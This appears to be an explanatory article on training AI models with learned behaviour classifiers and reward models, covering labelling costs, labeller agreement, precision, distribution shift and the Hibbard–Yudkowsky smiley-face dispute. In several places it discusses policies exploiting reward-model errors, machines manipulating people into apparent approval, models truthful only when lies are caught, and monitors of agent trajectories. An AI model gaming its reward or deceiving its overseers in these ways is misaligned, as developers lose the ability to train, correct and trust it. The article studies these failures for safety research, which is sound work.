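# Training AI models with a learned classifier of aligned and unaligned behaviour: the cost of labels and performance on new inputs

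## How a classifier of behaviour becomes a training signal

Developers often want AI systems to behave in ways that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, no formula separates honest answers from misleading ones, but people can usually tell them apart in a particular case. Developers can instead collect examples of AI behaviour, have people or machines label each one aligned (roughly, what developers and users would want) or unaligned, and train a machine-learning model, called a classifier, to reproduce those labels. The classifier can grade far more behaviour than any team could read, and developers can use its grades to train another AI model. Proposals of this kind go back to at least 2001, and a version of the method helped to produce ChatGPT.

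A *behaviour classifier* takes a piece of AI behaviour, such as an answer or a record of an agent's actions, and outputs a score for how likely that behaviour is to be unaligned. It learns to reproduce *labels*, the judgements attached to its training examples. During training of the *policy*, the AI model whose behaviour is being shaped, the classifier scores what the policy does. The best-known classifier of this kind is the *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons of answers and gives each answer a number. Its scale is reversed, so a high number means a good answer. Reward models are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT before its release.

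### From examples to a score

The process has four steps: collecting examples, labelling them against a written standard, fitting a classifier to the labels, and using its scores in training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed these steps in *Safety Pretraining* to limit the harm a language model picks up in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from web text. Their examples were web pages rather than AI behaviour, but the procedure is the same. They wrote a prompt that defines levels of harm from 0 to 5, and GPT-4 used it to label 10,000 pages. They then fitted a small text model to the labels and used it to filter 600 billion tokens (fragments of words).

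Consistent labels depend largely on a written standard. If two labellers hold different ideas of "harmful", their labels conflict and no classifier can reproduce both. A standard can't settle some judgements. Intent, for example, is harder to label than an act, because a model may delete a file by mistake or as sabotage.

Labels from people are expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and notes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. A machine labeller is cheaper, but its agreement with people has to be measured. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, did this for a machine judge that accepted or rejected short pieces of training text, a task they had defined themselves. Six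 of the researchers wrote 120 reviews, and after about 50 revisions of its instructions the judge matched their verdicts roughly 80% of the time.

The classifier is trained with ordinary machine learning. For each example it outputs a probability p that the behaviour is unaligned, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, which is −log p if the label is "unaligned" and −log(1 − p) if the label is "aligned". The loss is largest for confident mistakes. If an example is labelled "unaligned", a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a p of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

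### Learning from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. A labeller picks the better answer, which Lambert points out is far easier than writing a good one. Hubinger (2020) writes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a major advantage of reward modelling is that it needs only human feedback on behaviour, which may be more reliable and easier to obtain than demonstrations of the right behaviour.

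To turn such choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards R_A and R_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates labellers who compare truthful answers with lies. It sets the reward at 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that a cheap labeller misses, and −1 for a lie that goes to a careful labeller. With these values, the cheap labeller prefers the lie to the truthful answer about 73% of the time, and the careful labeller does so about 12% of the time.

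A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise a loss, −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), over all the labelled pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair ranked correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair ranked wrongly by one point. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and even when a reward model ranks two dishonest answers correctly, you can't tell from its rewards that both are dishonest.

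### Four uses of a score

Before training starts, developers can run the classifier over the training data and either remove the text it flags or leave it in and tag it. Maini and colleagues tagged harmful passages by inserting a warning token at random positions, so that the model would learn to associate the token with harmful text. When the trained model generated text, they discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token.

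Removing harmful pages from the training data has had mixed results. In the same project, after further training on harmless mathematics problems, a model trained only on the safest pages complied with harmful requests 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for one trained on the raw data. The researchers think the model trained on the safest pages had never learned how to respond to unsafe material, which is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. Adding rewritten versions of the harmful pages, along with examples of refusals and moral lessons, lowered the rate to 20.0%.

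A model can also learn unaligned behaviour from data that looks clean. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's word-by-word probabilities for them. Before each update, a judge model discarded the 15–20% of student answers that it judged misaligned or incoherent. Llama students ended with a misalignment rate of 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it, and two other model families showed the same pattern. The students still learned misalignment from the teacher's probabilities for the remaining answers.

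A classifier may filter training data better if it is given a forecast of the failures that the data is likely to cause. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this by having a classifier with such a forecast drop the rows it judged responsible. On UltraChat, a real chat dataset, training on the remaining rows added the least misalignment in all four models tested, although for one of them a classifier without the forecast did equally well.

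The score is also useful after training, in *best-of-n sampling*. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the classifier scores them, and the user receives the one with the best score. The policy's weights don't change. Rejection sampling also generates and scores several answers per prompt, often 10 to 30, but then trains the policy on the highest-scoring ones. As a simple control, Lambert recommends training a second copy of the policy on randomly chosen answers. If the policy trained on the classifier's picks performs no better than this copy, the scores carry no useful information for that task.

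In preference training, the classifier can help decide which answer in a pair counts as the better one. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags probable lies. They sent flagged answers to an expensive, reliable labeller and the rest to a cheap one. A cheaper variant gives flagged answers a negative reward without sending them to the expensive labeller. In both versions, the classifier's score affects the policy indirectly, by shaping the labels that train a reward model, which then trains the policy.

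The most direct use is as a reward or penalty in reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the classifier scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make well-scored answers more likely. This loop repeats over many thousands of prompts. Developers rarely maximise the score alone, because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. The usual objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model:

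maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the learned reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference model.

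The optimal policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This probability can depend heavily on β. Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it two points above every alternative, all of which score the same. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the bad answer about seven times in a million. With β = 0.1, it gives the bad answer more than 99% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a policy that never produces the answer during training cannot learn to repeat it. Still, if the penalty is weak, one error in the reward model can determine most of the policy's answers. Even with a penalty, the quality of behaviour can fall while the learned reward keeps rising.

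### When most of the flags are wrong

A classifier gives each example a score, and developers choose a threshold above which an example is flagged. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of unaligned examples that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of aligned examples that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR), a single figure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random unaligned example above a random aligned one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike AUC, TPR and FPR, *precision* depends on how common unaligned behaviour is. It is the share of flagged examples that are unaligned, and it may be the most important measure for training.

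If 1,000 of a million transcripts (0.1%) are misaligned, a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 aligned transcripts, so only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged transcripts are misaligned. If training penalised everything the classifier flagged, more than nine in ten penalties would fall on acceptable behaviour, and the policy would learn to avoid the harmless features that trigger the classifier. Yet this classifier would typically have an AUC of around 0.95 or better, which sounds excellent. The table varies one number at a time.

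| Misaligned share | TPR | FPR | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Cutting false positives to a tenth raises precision almost sixfold, while catching every misaligned transcript barely improves it. This is why Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, switch to a variant of AUC for their strongest classifiers. This variant covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the lower rates.

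The misaligned share may be even lower than 0.1%. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories (records of an AI agent's work) for five months. The trade outlet SecurityBrief reported in 2026 that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, and many of the alerts came from staff testing the system. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the alerts do not give the true rate, but they suggest that such behaviour is rare in ordinary logs.

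Low precision also occurs in practice. Minder and colleagues ran the web-page classifier from *Safety Pretraining* on their own corpus, then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-rate 975 documents that the classifier had rated "severe". The stronger model confirmed the rating for 2.7% of them and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and lookups of who owns a web domain. The team still used the classifier. A flag only added a short moral comment to the document, so a false alarm did little harm and missing a document seemed worse. The trade-off between these errors would be quite different if the same scores were used as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The audit also covered only flagged documents, so it didn't measure how much the classifier missed.

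### Three ways for an input to be new

All these rates hold for a particular set of inputs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a classifier was trained on and those it later scores. It can arise in three ways, which need different tests.

A classifier may have to make the same judgement about a new topic, such as spotting lies in answers about tax law after learning to spot them in answers about medicine. Surface features of the new topic may make it flag honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a mismatch between the data for their lie detector and the data for the policy could raise false positives to impractical levels. In the fourth row of the table, where the false positive rate is 10%, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

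The kind of behaviour may also change, so that a classifier trained on harmful requests from users has to recognise an agent that takes dangerous actions nobody asked for. Martin and Roger tested almost exactly this. A model trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks gained 75% as much on the new task as one trained on that task directly, so training can evidently carry over well to a closely related task. But the same kind of training could also make a model keep answering the question it was trained on. Given conversations like those in its training data and a new instruction to say whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" to the harmful ones.

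The policy is the remaining source of new inputs. Training rewards answers that score well, including those the classifier wrongly scores highly, so the policy's answers drift towards the classifier's mistakes. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since even picking the best-scoring of many answers favours the ones the classifier overrates. A test set collected before training contains none of these answers, so a good result on it is weak evidence about what happens once training begins. The KL penalty slows the drift. Hubinger describes two further safeguards: people keep refining the reward model with feedback on the agent's latest behaviour, and the agent learns to halt in situations too far from its training.

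Every attempt to train a model this way therefore raises the question of how much money and expert time the labels required, and what errors cheap labels introduced. It also raises the question of whether the classifier remained accurate on new topics, new kinds of behaviour, and the output of a policy trained to get high scores from it.

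## Hibbard's proposal to reward an AI for human happiness, and the dispute it began

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that a learned classifier should supply the motives of machines more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected written laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine might search them for loopholes as a lawyer would.

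In the first stage of Hibbard's design, relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers then build the trained recogniser into a more capable machine as its reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The capable machine also learns to predict how happy people will be later, so that it can work towards their future happiness. Hibbard suggested predicting health and wealth as well.

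The recogniser serves as the behaviour classifier here, and the capable machine is the policy. But the labels describe people's expressions, not the machine's actions, so any action that produces the right expressions earns the reward. Hibbard did not estimate how many labelled faces and voices the recogniser would need, or how often labellers would agree about them.

Hibbard saw a danger that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He suggested in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) that the reward could keep counting people after their deaths, at the lowest possible happiness. Suppose happiness runs from −1 to 1, nine people are at 1 and one is at −0.5. The average is 0.85. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 1. If that person is still counted, at −1, the average falls to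 0.8, so the death lowers the machine's reward.

The 2004 paper also changed the recogniser, because Hibbard now thought a fixed one would be less safe when intelligent machines would change the world it had to judge. In the new design, one set of learning processes recognises humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as the recogniser currently defines it. Hubinger's safeguard, in which people keep correcting a reward model as the agent's behaviour changes, is similar. Hibbard's version is circular, however, because the agreement has to come from those the system already recognises as human. If the recogniser mistook an object for a person, that object's "agreement" would help to train it from then on.

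### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. That year he circulated a draft chapter on AI and global risk, in which he used the 2001 proposal as his example of a technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with such a reward would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. His *Magical Categories* (2008) explains the reasoning in more detail. It depends on three claims: many concepts fit the same labelled examples, a powerful machine will meet or create cases that nobody labelled, and optimisation will steer it towards the cases its classifier gets wrong.

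Yudkowsky used a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels to show how many concepts fit the same examples. There are 2^65,536 such images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. In a smaller example, with images of two by two pixels, there are 16 possible images and 65,536 ways to sort them into two groups. If people label ten of the images, 64 of the sortings still fit every label. Any unlabelled image is a smile in 32 of those 64 sortings and not in the other 32, so the learner can't classify it from the labels alone. A learner can classify unlabelled images only because of its *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

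The problem arises when the machine encounters things unlike its training examples. Yudkowsky imagined training a machine on smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, after which it encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts the molecular smileys fits the training set as well as a rule that rejects them. People reject them at once, but Yudkowsky thought this judgement drew on what they want the machine to do. For a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, they would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

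Developers could add molecular smileys to the training set, labelled "not a smile", but that only helps with cases somebody has already imagined. Yudkowsky (2006), replying to Hibbard on a public mailing list, pointed out that a machine early in its development cannot make molecular smileys, so it is never corrected for making them. Once it can, the reward from a vast number of them outweighs the effect of its makers' frowns.

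In some new cases, the labellers themselves don't yet know the answer. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. A machine could not learn whether ending her life support was murder from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case played no part in how the pictures were labelled.

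An error of this kind does little harm in a classifier that only sorts photographs. It becomes dangerous when a capable machine works to raise the classifier's score, because the machine can produce molecular smiley faces far more easily than happy people. The same thing happens on a small scale when a weak KL penalty lets a policy put most of its probability on one overrated answer.

Yudkowsky added a problem that improving the classifier would not fix. Even if it accepted exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, its labels would identify smiles rather than happiness. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a strong enough one can wire their faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version had the same weakness, since a machine rewarded for human agreement could manufacture things that resemble programmers expressing agreement.

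### The tank story and its doubtful origin

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story that people in AI had told for decades. In the story, the US Army wants a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each. It then classifies the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network does no better than chance. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

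In the story, the researchers tested the network on photographs it had never seen. The test did not reveal the flaw in the training set because the new photographs were taken on the same days and had the same flaw. A behaviour classifier with a similar flaw can also pass its test if its developers take the training and test examples from a single source.

The events probably never happened, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that the story might not be true. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions dating back to 1992 that disagree about what the network learned: the weather in some, the angle of the shadows in another, and, in the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search for the source, found an early printed version in which the story is called a "legend". The philosopher Hubert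 Dreyfus used nearly the same words in a book that year, without the word "legend" or a source.

The tank story most likely began with a remark from an audience member. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described training a network to detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. He was suggesting what might have gone wrong, but people who retold the story later presented it as what had happened. According to the urban-legend essay, the original researchers had built their dataset to avoid this problem.

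A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, is also misleading, because the researchers trained a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. The essay concludes that such flaws in datasets are real but that the tank story exaggerates them. The tank story illustrates a possible failure clearly, but it isn't evidence of how often classifiers fail this way.

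### Telling cases apart and classifying them

Hibbard had objected as soon as he read the draft chapter. He complained that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's, and that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea Hibbard had since replaced (Hibbard, 2006). His main argument was that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, developers could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than people and would not confuse a smiley with a face. He said Yudkowsky should not assume a recogniser too poor to make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

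In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's example was contradictory because its machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling two things apart is easy but does not show how to classify them. Any computer can check that two photographs are different strings of ones and zeros, but deciding which one counts as a positive example takes information that is in neither photograph. He reversed the tank story to illustrate this. Suppose the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days, used the same photographs and labels, and got a network that detected tanks. They would have called that network stupid too, although it would have done exactly what the Army wanted in the original story. Even a vastly larger network, given the same examples, could fail in the same way.

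This answers the charge of contradiction, at least for the 2001 design, in which the recogniser and the planner are separate and developers freeze the recogniser before the planner becomes powerful. The planner may correctly distinguish a smiley from a person and still receive the reward for making a smiley.

In his last and strongest reply, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and depend on such agreement to understand each other. He said that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for classifying as people do will learn this consensus, which clearly excludes molecular smileys. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the aim should be to "classify in the same way humans do", and conceded that borderline cases would remain. He also withdrew the hard-wired recogniser proposed in his 2001 paper, and said he would intervene if anyone tried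 to build a superintelligence from that paper.

Learning from people's agreement narrows the gap between the rule a machine learns and the one its makers intend, because people can judge new cases as they come up. It works less well if the machine can influence the judges. Yudkowsky had already asked what would make the machine count "Good job!" as agreement when a person says it but not when a tiny molecular speaker plays it. The consensus view would rule out the speaker, provided the machine has already learned the consensus correctly. But it would not rule out deceiving or changing real people until they sincerely agreed.

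Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but thought that the ability to form reliable deep abstractions might be the key to intelligence. If so, a very intelligent machine would probably have a concept of happiness that went beyond faces. Yudkowsky answered that one object can fall under many deep abstractions. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and a good for sale. He added that distinguishing smiles from happiness would not help Hibbard's machine, because it would go on pursuing smiles if it was rewarded for them.

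### What language models changed

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that language models had made part of the problem look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had suggested. That part, which they called the value identification problem, is to produce an explicit function that people can consult and that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett did not say that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values.

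Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already close to such a function, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of following their words literally. Developers could soon ask a model of this kind whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. That would not make any AI care about the answer, but it would give developers a function to put into the machine, which in Hibbard's terms is the recogniser.

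Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, tried the original example by asking a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it gave the answer a person would. Turner also thought that Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong conclusion from the enormous number of possible concepts, because the biases of real learning systems turned out to favour useful rules. Yudkowsky's essay also mocks the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now relies on a neural network trained on board positions.

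The smiley test is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky's essay and years of argument about it were on the web, so the right answer may well have been in the model's training data. Another reader objected that a model trained to please human raters would give the answer they liked, whatever it would do with more power.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. The hard part, in his view, was getting the machine to prefer what people approve of, and the complexity of human values mattered because it made this harder. His colleague Rob Bensinger had earlier summed up the position as "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

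Bensinger had also argued, in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, that an AI might be clever enough to design its more powerful successors before it understood human values. By the time a successor did understand them, it could be too late to change its goals. Barnett's evidence is relevant here because GPT-4 could answer moral questions when it was still far from able to design such a successor. Developers can therefore use its understanding while they still control the training.

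It is harder to establish whether developers can shape what a model wants. A defender of Yudkowsky's view argued that experience corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its bad preferences, because a poor grasp of physics leads to wrong predictions, while a machine with no concern for people can predict as well as any other. A critic replied that developers decide what to penalise in training, so they can correct bad behaviour as firmly as bad predictions. Developers train with a behaviour classifier for this reason.

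The reply to the critic was that training acts on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one policy tells the truth because it avoids deceiving people, and another tells the truth because lies lower its score. A perfect classifier gives both the same reward throughout training. Their behaviour may differ only when a lie would go undetected. So even if a classifier recognises a value perfectly, the policy may not be motivated by that value. Developers have to test for this separately, in situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

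Nate Soares, also at the institute, raised a different objection, to the recogniser itself. He argued that the difficult part is finding concepts that stay good when a powerful system optimises for them, rather than working out what to do when a woman in labour needs to reach hospital and the car has a flat tyre. A model can match people on everyday dilemmas without having found any such concepts. He recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which a machine constructs an outcome that only looks good, and people rate it highly. A classifier that predicts human ratings perfectly would also give that outcome a high rating.

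Barnett replied that GPT-4 understood far subtler moral questions than flat tyres, and asked Soares to name something people could do that models still could not do by 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on data through 1990 would not come up with the indirect methods that people have since proposed for giving a superintelligence its goals, such as having it work out what humanity would want if it knew more. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially. A model could fail because it lacked philosophical originality and still be an excellent judge of outcomes.

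Barnett weakened one of Yudkowsky's claims. Labels alone still cannot determine a concept, but a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already favours the concepts people use, so developers may need far fewer labels to pick out one of those concepts than to teach it from nothing. Hibbard's claim is also weaker, because a more intelligent planner does not correct a reward that someone else fixed in advance, and Hibbard himself gave up the fixed recogniser.

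Nobody in the dispute denied that a powerful machine would meet new cases. The disagreement was about how badly a good classifier would perform on those cases, and whether a policy trained on its scores would find its mistakes faster than people could correct them. Researchers can study both questions without a superintelligence, by testing reward models on unfamiliar inputs and training policies against those models to see when the behaviour gets worse.

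## Human preference labels for chat assistants: price, volume and agreement

Hibbard's proposal left open how much labelling would be needed, but developers of chat assistants have had to pay for labels. Several have published how many comparisons of answers they collected, who made them and what instructions the labellers followed.

### Who did the labelling

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A screening test measured how closely candidates matched the researchers' rankings and judgements of sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

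The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four ranked answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. These gave less information than the same number of separate judgements would have, because pairs from one ranking are closely related. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together and trained on them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

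The instructions also changed, so contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in the final evaluation.

Anthropic gave its labellers more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 162,000 comparisons, and at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. The workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers checked the workers' writing instead of their labels because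 they expected people who wrote well to judge well.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers from a newer version of the chat model, so Meta had to keep paying for new comparisons, which it collected in weekly batches.

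*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is more recent and much smaller than these three datasets, but has more checks. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Labellers of science questions needed a relevant degree, and labellers of code needed work experience in software. Three to five people judged each pair and gave a short written reason, so the comparisons took at least 121,000 labels.

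### How often labellers agree

OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

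Here p_o is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall mix. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two people label 100 answers and each flags 10 as unaligned. They flag five of the same answers and both pass 85, so they agree on 90%. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is the fairer measure here because they agree on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged.

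If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26. One pair of labellers can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower kappa. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two people who compared chat answers agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. Two AI judges agreed 84% of the time on similar comparisons, but their kappa was only 0.44, presumably because one side won most of the comparisons, which raised chance agreement.

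Wang and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.89. They weight each disagreement by the square of its distance on the rating scale, so mild disagreements lower kappa only slightly. They also calculated it after keeping only the three labels that agreed most for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart.

Filtering of this kind raises agreement regardless of how good the labellers are. If five people toss coins, at least three coins must land the same way, so keeping the three that agree most always gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's finer scale but can still be large. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 over about 12,000 pairs, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for a released version with 9,125 pairs. Most of that difference probably comes from filtering. Kappa measured before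 filtering is therefore better evidence of how hard the judgement is.

### What the labels cost

Bai and colleagues tried to pay all their workers significantly above California's minimum wage, but most prices per label come from other projects. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each human comparison costs $1.30. Their estimate starts from an earlier red-teaming project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. It covers the workers' pay but not recruitment or management.

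The price of a label depends heavily on how long the judgement takes. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Code takes longer to judge. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), labellers who also wrote down their reasons completed about six pairs an hour at roughly €15 an hour, or €2.50 a pair.

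Cheap labels can also become expensive after the bad ones are discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the work of 23 of the 41 had to be discarded, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

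Suppose a project budgets for 10,000 comparisons, with two people labelling every pair and a third settling any disagreement. If labellers agree 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's did, 2,740 pairs need a third label, which makes 22,740 labels in all.

| Plan for 10,000 comparisons | Labels | Price per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker per pair | 10,000 | $1.30 | $13,000 |
| Two crowdworkers, and a third if they disagree | 22,740 | $1.30 | $29,562 |
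| The same, for code with written reasons | 22,740 | €2.50 | €56,850 |

The extra $16,562 in the second row buys more accurate labels. If every pair has a right answer and labellers make mistakes independently and equally often, agreement of 72.6% means each labeller is wrong about 16% of the time. The majority vote of three labellers is then wrong about 7% of the time.

Double labelling may still be a poor use of the money. As a rough rule, if a share e of labels is wrong at random, each label is worth (1 − 2e)² of a perfect one for training. By this rule, the 10,000 double-labelled pairs are worth about 7,300 perfect labels, while the same $29,562 would buy single labels for 22,740 different pairs, worth about 10,300. Because of the cost, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Double labelling makes more sense for a test set, where developers need to know whether a particular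 answer is right.

### What wrong labels do to the classifier

Random labelling mistakes shrink the reward gap that a reward model learns between two answers, but don't reverse it. Suppose 95% of careful labellers would prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward should then be 2.9 points higher. If one label in five is wrong at random, A wins only 77% of the comparisons and the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. A still has the higher reward, and more labels will make the estimate more precise.

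Consistent labelling errors do more harm than random ones. If labellers usually prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know", the reward model learns the same preference, and more labels of the same kind strengthen it. High agreement doesn't rule this out, because labellers can all make the same mistake.

Wrong labels also make a classifier's test results less informative. If 16% of the labels in a test set were wrong, a perfect classifier would score 84%. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the reward models were right.

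Close comparisons are hardest for both reward models and people. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model matched the labeller on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was "significantly better". On pairs where the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure, it matched only 54.7%, not much better than guessing.

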